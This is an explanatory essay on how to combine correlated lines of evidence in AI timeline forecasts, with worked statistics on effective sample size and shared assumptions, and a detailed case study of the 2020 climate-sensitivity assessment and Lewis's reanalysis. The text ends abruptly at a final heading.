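# Combining lines of evidence in AI timeline forecasts when the evidence shares assumptions

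## How lines of evidence are combined, and what a shared assumption costs

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone, such as being able to do all of a software engineer's work. A forecaster might give the milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 50% chance before 2033, and spread the remaining 50% over later decades. Forecasters work from indirect evidence. Some survey AI researchers. Some estimate how much computation the milestone would take and when a company could afford it. Others extend the trend in benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI models) or in AI companies' revenue.

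Each of these is a line of evidence, meaning a body of data and reasoning that yields its own estimate of the date. When several lines give about the same year, forecasters tend to grow more confident than any single line would make them, and often they should. How much more confident they should be depends on whether the lines could all be wrong for the same reason. If five forecasts all assume that spending on AI will keep growing as it has, a slump in spending would undermine all five, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts.

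The arithmetic of this problem predates AI forecasting and comes mostly from statisticians who study expert opinion and from philosophers of science.

### Conditional independence

A family wants to know when its new kitchen will be ready. The builder adds up the remaining jobs and estimates ten weeks. The neighbours installed a kitchen of the same size last year, which took eleven weeks. These two lines of evidence nearly agree.

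Someone who knows that the kitchen will take sixteen weeks has seen the builder's estimate, which is six weeks short, but not the estimate from the neighbours' kitchen. Whether she should expect that one to be short too depends on why the builder was wrong. If he forgot the plumbing, she has no reason to, because his mistake has nothing to do with the neighbours. But if both estimates are based on suppliers delivering as promptly as they did last year, and this year every supplier is late, then the builder's shortfall is a hint of late deliveries, which would make the other estimate too short by about as much.

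Two lines of evidence are conditionally independent if, given the true answer, knowing the error in one would not help you predict the error in the other. The neighbours' experience and the builder who forgot the plumbing meet that condition. The two estimates that rely on prompt deliveries do not, because they have a shared assumption, a premise that would cause errors in several lines at once if it were false.

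The phrase "once the true answer is given" matters because two good estimates should rise and fall together from one kitchen to the next, as both track the size of the job. Only the correlation that remains after subtracting the truth is a problem. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, state the same condition for measuring instruments. For someone who already knows whether the thing under test is present, a positive report from one instrument does not change the chance of a positive report from another.

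### Multiplying, mixing and discarding

Forecasters who hold several estimates do one of three things with them, or some blend of the three.

The first way to combine lines of evidence is to multiply their likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a method gives the result "soon" four times as often when the milestone is near as when it is not. That result has a likelihood ratio of 4, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by 4. A prior probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, becomes 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. A second method with the same ratio multiplies the odds by 4 again, provided that the two are conditionally independent. For dates, each line of evidence assigns a likelihood to every possible year, and the forecaster multiplies these likelihoods year by year, then rescales the results to sum to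 one. The 2020 assessment of climate sensitivity combined its lines of evidence in this way.

The second is to mix the estimates by taking a weighted average of their distributions. Statisticians call the result a mixture or a linear pool, and it is one of several rules for pooling expert opinion. The third is to discard an estimate, or give it less weight, because it conflicts with something the forecaster considers better established.

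These operations can give very different answers from the same inputs. Suppose two lines of evidence give normal distributions (bell curves), one centred on 2028 and the other on 2036, each with a standard deviation of 4 years. If every year was equally probable beforehand, multiplying the distributions adds their precisions, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. Each variance is 16, so the combined precision is 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. The combined distribution is centred midway, at 2032, with a variance of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.8 years.

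Mixing the two distributions in equal parts amounts to tossing a coin to choose one and then drawing a date from it. The average is again 2032. The variance is 32, which is the 16 within each distribution plus another 16 because each centre lies 4 years from the average. The standard deviation is therefore 5.7 years, twice that of the product.

| Operation | Centre | Standard deviation | Chance before 2028 | Chance after 2040 |
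|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply (flat prior) | 2032 | 2.8 years | 8% | 0.2% |
| Mix in equal parts | 2032 | 5.7 years | 26% | 8% |
| Discard the 2036 estimate | 2028 | 4.0 years | 50% | 0.1% |

The chance of a date after 2040 is more than thirty times larger under the mixture than under the product.

Multiplying suits a forecaster who assumes that both methods measure the same date, that both are as accurate as stated, and that their errors are unrelated. Mixing suits a forecaster who thinks either method might be the right one but can't tell which, or who only wants to report the average opinion of several people. The difference is clearest when the lines agree. If both centres had been 2032, the product would still have a standard deviation of 2.8 years, while the mixture would have one of 4.0 years, the same as either line alone. So a forecaster who mixes gains no precision from agreement,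 which leaves the forecast too wide if the lines really are independent.

Multiplying also has a flaw, which is that the width of the product of two such curves does not depend on how far apart they are. Two estimates centred on 2028 and 2060 multiply to 2044, still with a standard deviation of 2.8 years, even though 2044 is four standard deviations from the centre of each estimate. At least one of the claimed accuracies is almost certainly wrong, so the forecaster should check the inputs, but the disagreement cannot be seen in the width of the product.

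Before combining estimates, a forecaster can discard any that don't deserve to enter the calculation. This can be sound, as when the family with the kitchen ignores a brochure that promises the whole job in a weekend. A milder option is to keep the doubtful estimate but give it less weight. For example, mixing the two curves above at three to one in favour of 2028 gives a centre of 2030 and a standard deviation of 5.3 years.

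When a forecaster discards an estimate, the final spread doesn't show the omission. For example, five estimates of 2028, 2030, 2032, 2036 and 2050 span 22 years. Without 2050, the other four span eight years, and a reader who is shown only those four sees fairly close agreement, part of which comes from the forecaster's choice to drop the fifth. If the forecaster dropped 2050 because it conflicted with a premise the other four share, their agreement is no evidence for that premise.

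### The effective number of lines

Real lines of evidence are usually partly redundant. In the standard treatment of this case, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. They also derived upper limits on that information and found them "remarkably low".

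The simplest case takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose that n lines each give an estimate equal to the truth plus an error, that every error has the same variance s², and that every pair of errors has the same correlation r. By symmetry the best way to combine them is a plain average. The variance of that average is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

variance of the average = [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = (s² / n) × [1 + (n − 1) r]

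If there were m fully independent lines instead, the variance of their average would be s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of lines:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Five lines at r = 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.67, independent lines. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at r = 0.5 no number of lines is equivalent to more than 2 independent ones.

| Correlation of errors | 2 lines | 5 lines | 10 lines | Any number of lines |
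|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

The limit arises because each error has a common part, with variance r s², and a private part, with variance (1 − r) s². Averaging over more lines shrinks the contribution of the private parts toward zero but leaves the common part unchanged. In the earlier example, where each line has a standard deviation of 4 years, the average of five independent lines would have a standard deviation of 1.8 years. With r = 0.5, the figure would be 3.1 years for five lines and would approach 2.8 years as more were added.

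The r in the formula can stand for an average, so the pairs of lines need not all have the same correlation. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) gives some support for this. It uses a survey of professional economic forecasters to track how the accuracy of a simple average improves as the group gets larger. The improvement depends on the average dispersion and average dependence of the forecasters' errors, so a crowd with varied pairwise correlations behaves like one in which every pair has the same correlation. The gains from adding forecasters fall off sharply in these data, as Makridakis and Winkler also found in 1983 when they averaged statistical forecasting methods. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) similarly concludes that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

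Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects some measurements of r. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many advertising pages the magazine would sell in a year. They all used the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between any two people's estimates was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

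These are correlations between opinions, though, and the derivation above needs correlations between errors. Two experts who are both always right have perfectly correlated opinions but no errors to correlate. Broomell and Budescu point to a version of the formula, from work by Hogarth in 1978, that uses correlations between opinions. In that version, the square root of m is the group average's correlation with the outcome divided by that of a typical member's opinion. For the thirteen at *Time*, m is 1.6, so their average should correlate with sales about 1.26 times as strongly as a typical member's opinion does.

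Broomell and Budescu also model the source of the overlap, treating each judge's opinion as a weighted average of the available cues plus some random error. The correlation between two judges rises if the cues are correlated, if there are more cues, or if the judges weight them alike, and it falls as the judges' random errors grow. The correlation among the cues matters most. Someone looking for independent lines of evidence therefore can't treat a low correlation as proof of merit, because random error lowers it too.

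### When one assumption carries all the lines

A correlation describes errors that overlap to some degree, but the effect of a shared assumption is often closer to all-or-nothing. If the assumption holds, the lines of evidence are informative, and if it fails, they all go wrong at once. A small made-up example shows how this affects a likelihood ratio.

Suppose that five lines of evidence each give one of two results, "soon" or "not soon". If the milestone is near, each line gives "soon" with probability 0.8. If it is not near, the probability that each line gives a false "soon" depends on an assumption that all five share. That probability is 0.2 if the assumption holds and 0.8 if it fails. When the assumption fails, the lines provide no evidence, because each is equally likely to give "soon" whether or not the milestone is near. The assumption has a 0.5 chance of failing. The forecaster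 starts with a 20% probability that the milestone is near, and all five lines give "soon".

A forecaster who forgets that the assumption might fail gives each line a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Five such ratios multiply to 1,024, which raises the probability from 20% to 99.6%.

A more careful forecaster allows for the failure separately for each line of evidence. If the milestone is not near, one line gives "soon" with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. That looks suitably modest, but multiplying five such ratios gives 10.5, which moves her forecast from 20% to 72%.

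That is still wrong, because it lets the assumption fail for one line and hold for the next. The assumption fails for all the lines or for none, so the forecaster has to calculate the probability of all five results together. If the milestone is near, five "soon" results have probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328. If it is not near, they have probability 0.5 × 0.2⁵ + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ = 0.164, almost all of which comes from the case where the assumption fails. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.0, which raises the probability that the milestone is near from 20% to 33%.

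In general, let f be the probability that the assumption fails, and let k be the ratio of false to true "soon" results when it holds (here 0.2/0.8, or one quarter). Then n agreeing lines have the likelihood ratio

1 / [f + (1 − f) kⁿ]

As n grows, kⁿ approaches zero and the ratio rises toward an upper limit of 1/f, where f is the probability that the assumption fails. In the example the limit is 2. One line gives a ratio of 1.60, two give 1.88, three give 1.97 and five give 2.00, so lines after the second add very little.

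The formula makes it fairly clear that a forecaster's next month of work is better spent testing the shared assumption, or finding a line of evidence that doesn't need it, than adding another line that does. A sixth line that relies on the same assumption would move the 33% by a fraction of a percentage point. Examining the assumption closely enough to reduce its chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the ceiling to 10, and the same five results would then raise the initial 20% to 71%. Alternatively, a single new line that does not need the assumption, with a plain ratio of 4, would raise the 33% to 67%. If that line depended on a separate assumption with a 0.5 chance of failing, the estimate would still reach 44%, a larger increase than the last four of the original five lines produced together.

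The ceiling depends on two conditions. First, f must be the probability that the assumption fails given that the milestone is not near, which can be well above the overall probability that it fails. For example, if the assumption is that spending on AI keeps growing, spending is more likely to have stalled in a world where the milestone is far off. Second, a failed assumption must push the lines of evidence toward the same wrong answer. If it scattered them instead, five matching results would be unlikely to come from a failed assumption, and the calculation would change. Philosophers have argued over almost exactly this second point for two decades.

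### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things equal, more diverse evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than less diverse evidence does. Landes (2021) finds the thesis in Keynes, Carnap and Hempel, among others. It has exceptions in several of the models that philosophers have built to test it.

Bovens and Hartmann asked in 2002, and again in a book the following year, whether a second positive report confirms a hypothesis more if it comes from the same instrument as the first or from a new, independent one. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable and always gives the right answer, or fully unreliable and gives a positive report with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. The experimenter does not know which kind she has.

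A second positive report from a new instrument supports the hypothesis more than one from the old instrument only if the chance that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable one gives a negative report, is below one half. Above one half, the second report from the old instrument gives more support. This is because an unreliable instrument, which reports at random, is unlikely to give two positive reports in a row if it seldom gives positive ones. Two positive reports from the same instrument are therefore good evidence that it is reliable, which makes its reports stronger evidence for the hypothesis.

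Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 20%, an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable instrument gives a positive report 20% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. One positive report raises the hypothesis's probability to 36%. A second positive report raises it to 56% if it comes from an independent instrument, but to 64% if it comes from the same one. The two reports from the same instrument also raise the probability that it is reliable from 20% to 56%. Agreement between dependent sources can therefore justifiably raise trust in what they share.

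Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, accepted the mathematics of Bovens and Hartmann's model but objected to how it represents unreliability. Suppose an economist wants to know whether long unemployment benefits cause unemployment. She computes the correlation between the two across countries, then runs the same command on the same data again. In the model, if the procedure is unreliable, the two runs may well disagree. In practice, the computer would return the same result, and if a hidden common cause distorts the correlation, it distorts both runs identically.

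His other example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Claveau argues that getting the same speed again with the same apparatus would not have persuaded physicists, since they already suspected a constant error in the setup. Another group, ICARUS, could provide a better check because it used a different detector, though it was only partly independent because it used the same neutrino beam. The official explanation was a defect on OPERA's side.

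So Claveau replaced the randomiser with a source that, if unreliable, has a fixed bias toward either positive or negative reports. A second report from the same source then adds nothing, because it is bound to match the first. Two independent sources are always better than one source used twice, if there is any chance that they are reliable. The table shows the probability of the hypothesis after a run of positive reports, using the same numbers as before.

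| Positive reports | From separate sources | From one source, random if unreliable | From one source, biased if unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 56% | 64% | 36% |
| 5 | 94% | 99.5% | 36% |

Five agreeing reports from a single source either give near-certainty or add nothing to the first report, and those columns differ only in the assumption about how the source fails. Claveau's model also contains the ceiling from the previous section. If an unreliable source is certain to lean positive, his formula reduces to a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 divided by the probability that the source is unreliable.

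This would have rescued the thesis, but Claveau also considered partly independent sources, which are the usual case. He added a parameter that runs from fully shared reliability to full independence, and found that support for the hypothesis does not always rise as independence increases. In one kind of exception, the experimenter already thinks the sources are almost certainly unreliable and probably biased toward "yes". A second "yes" from a slightly different source then looks like more of the same bias, and confidence can drop below where a single report had left it. These exceptions require a source that is at least 82% likely to be unreliable, and Claveau suggested reading them as a warning against very weak sources. The effect can also be tiny. If sources are 95% likely to be unreliable, and 95% likely to lean positive if they are, his formula gives a likelihood ratio of 1.055 for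 fully shared reliability and 1.052 for slightly independent sources. Landes attributes the exceptions to Claveau's way of measuring partial independence. They do seem to depend on that choice, because if one models partial independence as a simple weighted average of the two extremes, the ratio always rises with independence, whatever numbers one uses.

*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, gives a sturdier exception. It distinguishes between using sources that fail for different reasons and testing different consequences of the hypothesis. Fully separate sources always confirmed more than fully shared ones, but testing different consequences did not always help, even when the sources were probably reliable. Suppose a source is 80% likely to be reliable and, if it is not, 80% likely to have a positive bias. Let each consequence hold 30% of the time if the hypothesis is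 true and 10% if it is false. Two positive reports from that source on one consequence have a likelihood ratio of 1.67, while positive reports on two different consequences have a ratio of only 1.38. A reliable source would rarely find both consequences present, whereas a positively biased source reports everything as present, so the second positive report is also evidence that the source is biased. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

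In all these models, an unreliable source gives no information about the hypothesis, which is an idealisation. A clock that runs five minutes slow is unreliable, but someone who knows the error can still use it to tell the time. Osimani and Landes vary the treatment of reliability again in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*. Their comparison with the earlier models supports the suggestion from the table above that the weight of consistent results depends on how one assumes sources go wrong.

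For a timeline forecaster, the effect of a shared assumption depends on whether its failure would make the lines drift apart or move together. In the earlier example, where all five lines came out "soon", a failed assumption made false "soon" results common, and the forecaster's probability that the milestone was near rose only from 20% to 33%. Her trust in the assumption fell from 50% to 17%, because a failed assumption would produce the five matching results that she had thought improbable. If a failed assumption instead turned each line into a coin toss, whether or not the milestone was near, five "soon" results would be unlikely to occur by chance. The likelihood ratio would then be 11.4, her probability would rise from 20% to 74%, and her trust in the assumption would rise from 50% to 68%.

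If several AI forecasting models take the same growth rate as an input and that rate is too high, their forecasts will all be too early, and their agreement can't reveal the error. The case is different when several models use one faulty dataset in quite different ways. The fault may well make one forecast too early and another too late, so agreement between them is some evidence that the dataset is sound. A forecaster who wants to count agreement between dependent lines of evidence has to argue that an error in their shared premise would push them in different directions.

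## Climate sensitivity: three lines of evidence in one estimate

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Several kinds of evidence help estimate it, but none is conclusive. In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council, led by Jule Charney, put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same range, with at least a 66% chance that the true value lay inside it.

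Twenty-five scientists then tried to narrow the range with a formal calculation. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) multiplied the likelihoods from three lines of evidence and obtained a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 K, less than half as wide as the old one. Much of that narrowing depends on the lines being largely independent. The group stated this assumption, listed errors the lines might share, and calculated how some of them would change the result.

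### An energy budget in place of a measurement

Nobody can directly measure how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the Earth. Carbon dioxide has not yet doubled, and the oceans are still absorbing heat. In climate models (computer simulations of the atmosphere and ocean), the oceans take more than a thousand years to finish warming after a doubling. Every estimate therefore starts from something else that people can observe, and needs a theory to connect it with a doubling.

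The usual theory of climate sensitivity is an energy budget. Doubling carbon dioxide traps about 4.0 watts per square metre of extra heat, called the forcing. The planet then warms until it sends that much extra heat to space. If it sends out 1.30 watts per square metre more for each degree of warming, the budget balances after 4.0/1.30 = 3.1 K. The extra heat sent out per degree is called the feedback parameter, and most of the uncertainty about climate sensitivity comes from not knowing its exact value.

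Because the feedback parameter is in the denominator, equal errors above and below its central value change the sensitivity by different amounts. If its standard deviation is 0.44, raising the parameter by one standard deviation, to 1.74, lowers the sensitivity by 0.8 K from its central value, to 2.3 K, while reducing the parameter by the same amount, to 0.86, raises the sensitivity by 1.6 K, to 4.7 K. High sensitivities are therefore harder to exclude than low ones.

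All three lines also have to estimate the same quantity. Sherwood and colleagues chose one that approximates the full equilibrium warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Climate modellers calculate it by quadrupling carbon dioxide in a simulation, extending the trend from the first 150 years to the point where the energy budget balances, and halving the resulting warming. In the few simulations that run long enough for a comparison, the true equilibrium warming averages 6% higher.

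### What each line contributes

One line of evidence comes from physics. A warmer surface radiates more heat, which limits the warming. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Clouds can amplify or reduce the warming. Sherwood and colleagues estimated six such feedbacks from satellite observations, present-day weather variations and detailed simulations of clouds, then added them up. The total was 1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so this line alone gives a central estimate near 3.1 K.

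Another line of evidence is the warming since industrialisation, nearly 1 K. In principle, a scientist can take the forcing so far, subtract the heat still going into the oceans, and divide by the warming to get the feedback parameter. One difficulty is that aerosols, fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, have cooled the planet by an uncertain amount. If they cooled it a lot, they have hidden much of the warming from greenhouse gases, and the sensitivity is high.

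The other difficulty is that the warming has been uneven. In the tropical Pacific, warm regions have warmed more than cool ones, and in climate models this pattern produces clouds that reflect more sunlight. If the pattern is temporary, the planet will warm more per unit of forcing in future than it has so far. According to a later reanalysis by Nicholas Lewis, correcting for this "pattern effect" raises the sensitivity implied by the group's central inputs from 3.4 K to 5.8 K.

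The remaining line of evidence comes from past climates. At the height of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the planet was about 5 ± 1 K colder than before industrialisation. Lower greenhouse gas levels, bright ice sheets, dust and sparser vegetation together caused a forcing of about −8.4 ± 2 watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide causes a forcing of about 4.0 watts per square metre, so scaling the ice age cooling gives a sensitivity of 5 × 4.0/8.4 = 2.4 K. Feedbacks may work differently in a cold climate, and allowing for that moves the most likely sensitivity to 2.5 K. During the mid-Pliocene, about 3 million years ago, carbon dioxide was about 375 parts per million, compared with 284 before industrialisation, and the planet was about 3 K warmer. The most likely sensitivity based on that period is 3.2 K.

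Sherwood and colleagues also analysed a burst of warming 56 million years ago, the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, but left it out of their combined estimate, mainly because they could only guess how feedbacks differed in a world so unlike today's. Researchers reconstruct the event's temperatures and carbon dioxide levels from chemical traces much like those used for the Pliocene, so the two estimates probably share errors. In a trial that assumed those errors were 80% correlated, adding the event lowered the warm-period estimate and trimmed its upper tail, both slightly.

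### From likelihoods to a range

Sherwood and colleagues illustrate independence with a thermometer that has a standard error of 2 °C. If a second thermometer that uses a different technology gives the same reading, the combined error falls to 1.4 °C. If someone reads the original thermometer again, the error stays at 2 °C. If the second thermometer comes from the same manufacturer, one has to know what causes the thermometers' errors to judge how much the second reading reduces the combined error.

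Each line of evidence gives a likelihood for every candidate value of climate sensitivity, and multiplying these likelihoods assumes that the lines are independent given the true value. The estimates don't have to match. If one line shows that the sensitivity is above 3 K and another shows that it is between 0 and 4 K, together they place it between 3 and 4 K.

A simplified calculation with two lines of evidence shows how combining them reduces uncertainty. The group approximated the feedback parameter from physics as 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.44, and from historical warming as 1.07 with a standard deviation of 0.55. Weighting each by its precision gives 1.21 with a standard deviation of 0.34. The corresponding sensitivity is 4.0/1.21 = 3.3 K, the same as the median of the full calculation when it omits evidence from past climates.

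The product still needs a prior, the distribution someone would hold before seeing the evidence. The baseline prior treats all values of each feedback as equally probable. This favours low sensitivities, because a sensitivity interval of a given width covers less of the feedback scale as sensitivity rises. Sensitivities from 2 to 4 K correspond to feedback parameters from 2 down to 1, and sensitivities from 4 to 6 K correspond to parameters from 1 down to 0.67. The prior therefore gives the 2 to 4 K interval three times the weight of the 4 to 6 K interval.

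The group also tried an alternative prior that made every sensitivity up to 20 K equally probable. To construct it, they had to assume that the feedbacks tend to cancel, with a correlation of −0.83 between any one feedback and the sum of the other five. They knew of no physical reason for this, but kept the prior as a test.

A computer then drew 20 billion combinations of the uncertain quantities, calculated the sensitivity each implied, and weighted each combination by the product of the likelihoods. The weighted results have a median of 3.1 K, a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 K and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7 K.

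### Which values each line rules out

Sherwood and colleagues give probabilities and also list what would have to be true for climate sensitivity to be very low or very high. This approach, taken from earlier work by Bjorn Stevens and others, lets readers judge the evidence without accepting the priors.

A sensitivity of 1.5 K or less would require surprises in all three lines of evidence. Some type of cloud would have to counteract warming strongly, which neither satellites nor detailed cloud simulations suggest. Aerosols would have to have barely cooled the planet, or the lasting pattern of ocean warming would have to be far more uneven than expected. Both the ice-age cooling and the Pliocene warming would have to be smaller than the reconstructions indicate, unless feedbacks in warm climates differed much more than expected and the forcing was also stronger. For example, with a sensitivity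 of 1 K and an ice-age cooling of only 3 K, the forcing from the ice sheets would have to be about −8 watts per square metre, while most estimates lie between −2 and −4.

Past climates provide more of the evidence against high sensitivities. A sensitivity of 6 K would mean that low carbon dioxide alone cooled the ice-age planet by 4 K. Even if the total cooling was 7 K, at the edge of the estimates, ice sheets, dust and everything else would account for only 3 K. Their combined forcing would have to be about −2 watts per square metre, less than half the usual estimate. Cloud feedback would also have to be stronger than observations and simulations suggest. The historical record does little to exclude high sensitivities, because strong aerosol cooling or a large pattern effect could reconcile them with the warming so far.

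All three lines count against values below 2 K, and the last ice age is the strongest evidence against values above 4.5 K. The baseline calculation gives a 7% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 K, and the alternative prior raises that to 18%. The chance of a value below 2 K stays under 5% in every variant the group considered plausible. Almost all of the narrowing since the IPCC's 2013 report comes from raising the lower end.

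### Where the lines could share an error

Sherwood and colleagues divide shared errors into two kinds. A "reinforcing" error shifts two estimates in the same direction, so ignoring it makes the combined range too narrow. A "buffered" error shifts them in opposite directions and partly cancels, so ignoring it makes the range too wide, if anything. They chose to look for reinforcing errors and ignore buffered ones.

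They judged errors in the forcing to be mostly buffered. For example, if a doubling of carbon dioxide traps more heat than they assumed, the historical estimate should come down and the ice-age estimate should go up. Errors in the effect of aerosols should also move the two estimates in opposite directions, because aerosols have offset recent warming, while dust added to the ice-age cooling. Because aerosols are so complicated, the group also tested the extreme cases, in which the aerosol errors are fully correlated or fully opposed, and the final distribution changed only modestly.

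Climate models are a more obvious possible source of shared error, since all three lines of evidence use them. The group argued that each line depends on a different aspect of the models. In their account, the physics depends on how clouds respond to average warming, the historical record on regional ocean patterns, and the ice age evidence on how the atmosphere responds to ice sheets. They did not use the models' own sensitivities as evidence.

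A shared error could also enter more subtly, through the scientists' own judgement. Modellers know how much the Earth has warmed, and may have tuned their models to match or dropped ones that didn't. An error in the historical record could then have affected estimates of the feedbacks. To reduce this risk, the group checked the main feedbacks against observations and detailed simulations that don't depend on the warming record, and estimated aerosol forcing without using temperature trends. These precautions make the estimates less dependent, but they can't rule out that knowing roughly what answer to expect influenced someone's judgement of a cloud study.

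The group worried about only one reinforcing error, which involves the pattern of warming in the Pacific. Both the historical and the physical estimates assume that long-term warming will be fairly uniform, as models predict. If the uneven Pacific pattern is partly a lasting response to carbon dioxide, the models lack a feedback that limits warming, and both estimates are too high. To test this, the group treated half the variance in the pattern correction as an error shared by the two lines. The 90% range from those two lines alone widened from 2.2–6.9 K to 2.1–7.4 K.

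That change is small partly because the two estimates are only weakly correlated. The common error has a standard deviation of 0.21, which gives a correlation of about 0.18. By the formula for the effective number of lines, two equally accurate lines with that correlation are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. The one-half share was an assumption, though. If the two lines shared all of the variance in the pattern correction, the correlation would be 0.37, and the standard deviation of the combined feedback parameter would be 16% larger than under independence instead of 8%. Even then, most of the error in each line would not be shared with the other.

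Sherwood and colleagues removed whole lines of evidence to account for dependencies nobody had thought of. They also changed the prior, and separately replaced many of the bell curves with fatter-tailed distributions to allow for surprises.

| Calculation | Median | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.1 K | 2.6–3.9 K | 2.3–4.7 K |
| Without physical feedbacks | 3.1 K | 2.4–4.1 K | 2.0–5.2 K |
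| Without historical warming | 2.9 K | 2.3–3.7 K | 2.0–4.6 K |
| Without warm past climates | 3.1 K | 2.5–4.0 K | 2.2–5.1 K |
| Without cold past climates | 3.2 K | 2.6–4.1 K | 2.3–5.1 K |
| Without any past climates | 3.3 K | 2.6–4.6 K | 2.2–6.4 K |
| Fatter tails | 3.1 K | 2.5–4.0 K | 2.2–4.9 K |
| Prior uniform in sensitivity | 3.5 K | 2.8–4.5 K | 2.4–5.7 K |
| Same prior, without physical feedbacks | 3.7 K | 2.8–5.2 K | 2.3–6.9 K |

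The group's wider range of 2.3 to 4.5 K comes from this exercise. Removing historical warming sets the lower end, and changing the prior sets the upper end. The range also depends on a judgement of what is plausible, because the group did not use every row of the table. Removing all past climates gives an upper end of 4.6 K. Changing the prior and dropping the physics together gives 5.2 K, but the group considered that combination too extreme because it dismisses most of what scientists understand about the climate.

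Sherwood and colleagues describe the results of leaving out one line of evidence at a time as a generous upper limit on the effect of dependence between any two lines, because removing one of the pair discards its independent information along with the overlap. This is reasonable for a pair, but it works less well for an error common to all three lines, because the remaining two would still agree and the range would barely move. The fat-tailed test has a similar limit, since it treats large unexpected errors in each line as independent. Sherwood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out major unexpected dependencies, but they argue against one on physical grounds. They find it hard to imagine a strong unknown feedback that leaves no trace in either the historical record or past climates, unless a second unexpected effect happened to hide it.

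### Lewis's reanalysis

Lewis, who co-wrote a 2018 paper that estimated a sensitivity of about 1.7 K from historical warming, published his reanalysis of the calculation in 2022. His final median was 2.16 K, with a 66% range of 1.75 to 2.7 K and a 90% range of 1.55 to 3.2 K. His result gives a 36% chance that sensitivity is below 2 K. He changed both the statistical method and the data, and the two changes moved the estimate in opposite directions.

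He objected to letting investigators choose the prior, so he computed one from how informative the evidence would be at each possible sensitivity. His aim was for 90% ranges to contain the true value in about 90% of repeated uses. He also argued that the 2020 group had calculated some of their likelihoods wrongly, giving high sensitivities too little weight. With the group's own data, his changes to the method raised the median from 3.1 to 3.2 K and the top of the 90% range from 4.7 to about 5.05 K.

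The entire reduction came from the data. Lewis introduced his revisions in stages, beginning with those he considered least debatable.

| Stage, each added to the last | Median |
|---|---|
| Original data, Lewis's method | 3.2 K |
| Revised carbon dioxide forcing and newer IPCC figures for other historical forcings | about 2.65 K |
| Newer evidence on the Pliocene and the pattern effect | about 2.4 K |
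| Weaker cloud feedback | 2.25 K |
| Revised ice-age cooling and forcing | 2.15 K |
| Weaker aerosol forcing | 2.16 K |

Part of the drop comes from a correction that several lines of evidence share. In most climate models, the feedback parameter falls during the 150 years after carbon dioxide quadruples, so a straight line fitted through the whole period gives a smaller forcing than the real one. Lewis argued that anyone who uses the feedback parameter from that fit must also use its smaller forcing, which is about 0.86 times the full value. This correction alone lowers the estimates from physics and from historical warming by 14% each. A related change to the ratio between equilibrium warming and the 150-year measure used in its place lowers the estimates from past climates by about 7%.

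Lewis says the 2020 group recognised the forcing problem but neglected it. If he is right about its size, it is a reinforcing error that their omission tests would not have revealed. The shared premise is a step in converting feedbacks to warming. That step remains in the physics when the historical record is dropped, and no particular body of data would expose it.

The revised lines also agree better than the originals did. The medians that Lewis calculated for the separate lines and periods range from 2.4 to 6.1 K with the 2020 data, and from 1.9 to 2.4 K with his own. Judged by agreement alone, his analysis would be preferable. But Lewis chose the revisions to every line himself, and they lowered all of them, so the agreement may partly reflect his judgement of which studies to trust.

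Steven Sherwood and Chris Forest replied from the 2020 side in a 2024 opinion article. According to Lewis's *Addressing misconceptions about climate sensitivity research* (2025), they questioned whether anyone had really narrowed the uncertainty since 2020 and challenged several parts of his analysis. In a peer-reviewed response, *Comment on "Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (2025), Lewis denied having ruled out high sensitivities on the basis of historical evidence and maintained that he had found and corrected errors in the 2020 calculation. By his own calculation, the new likelihood method moves the median by only about 0.1 K, so the headline numbers depend much more on his disagreement with the group over inputs, which accounts for about 1 K.

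### The IPCC's assessed range

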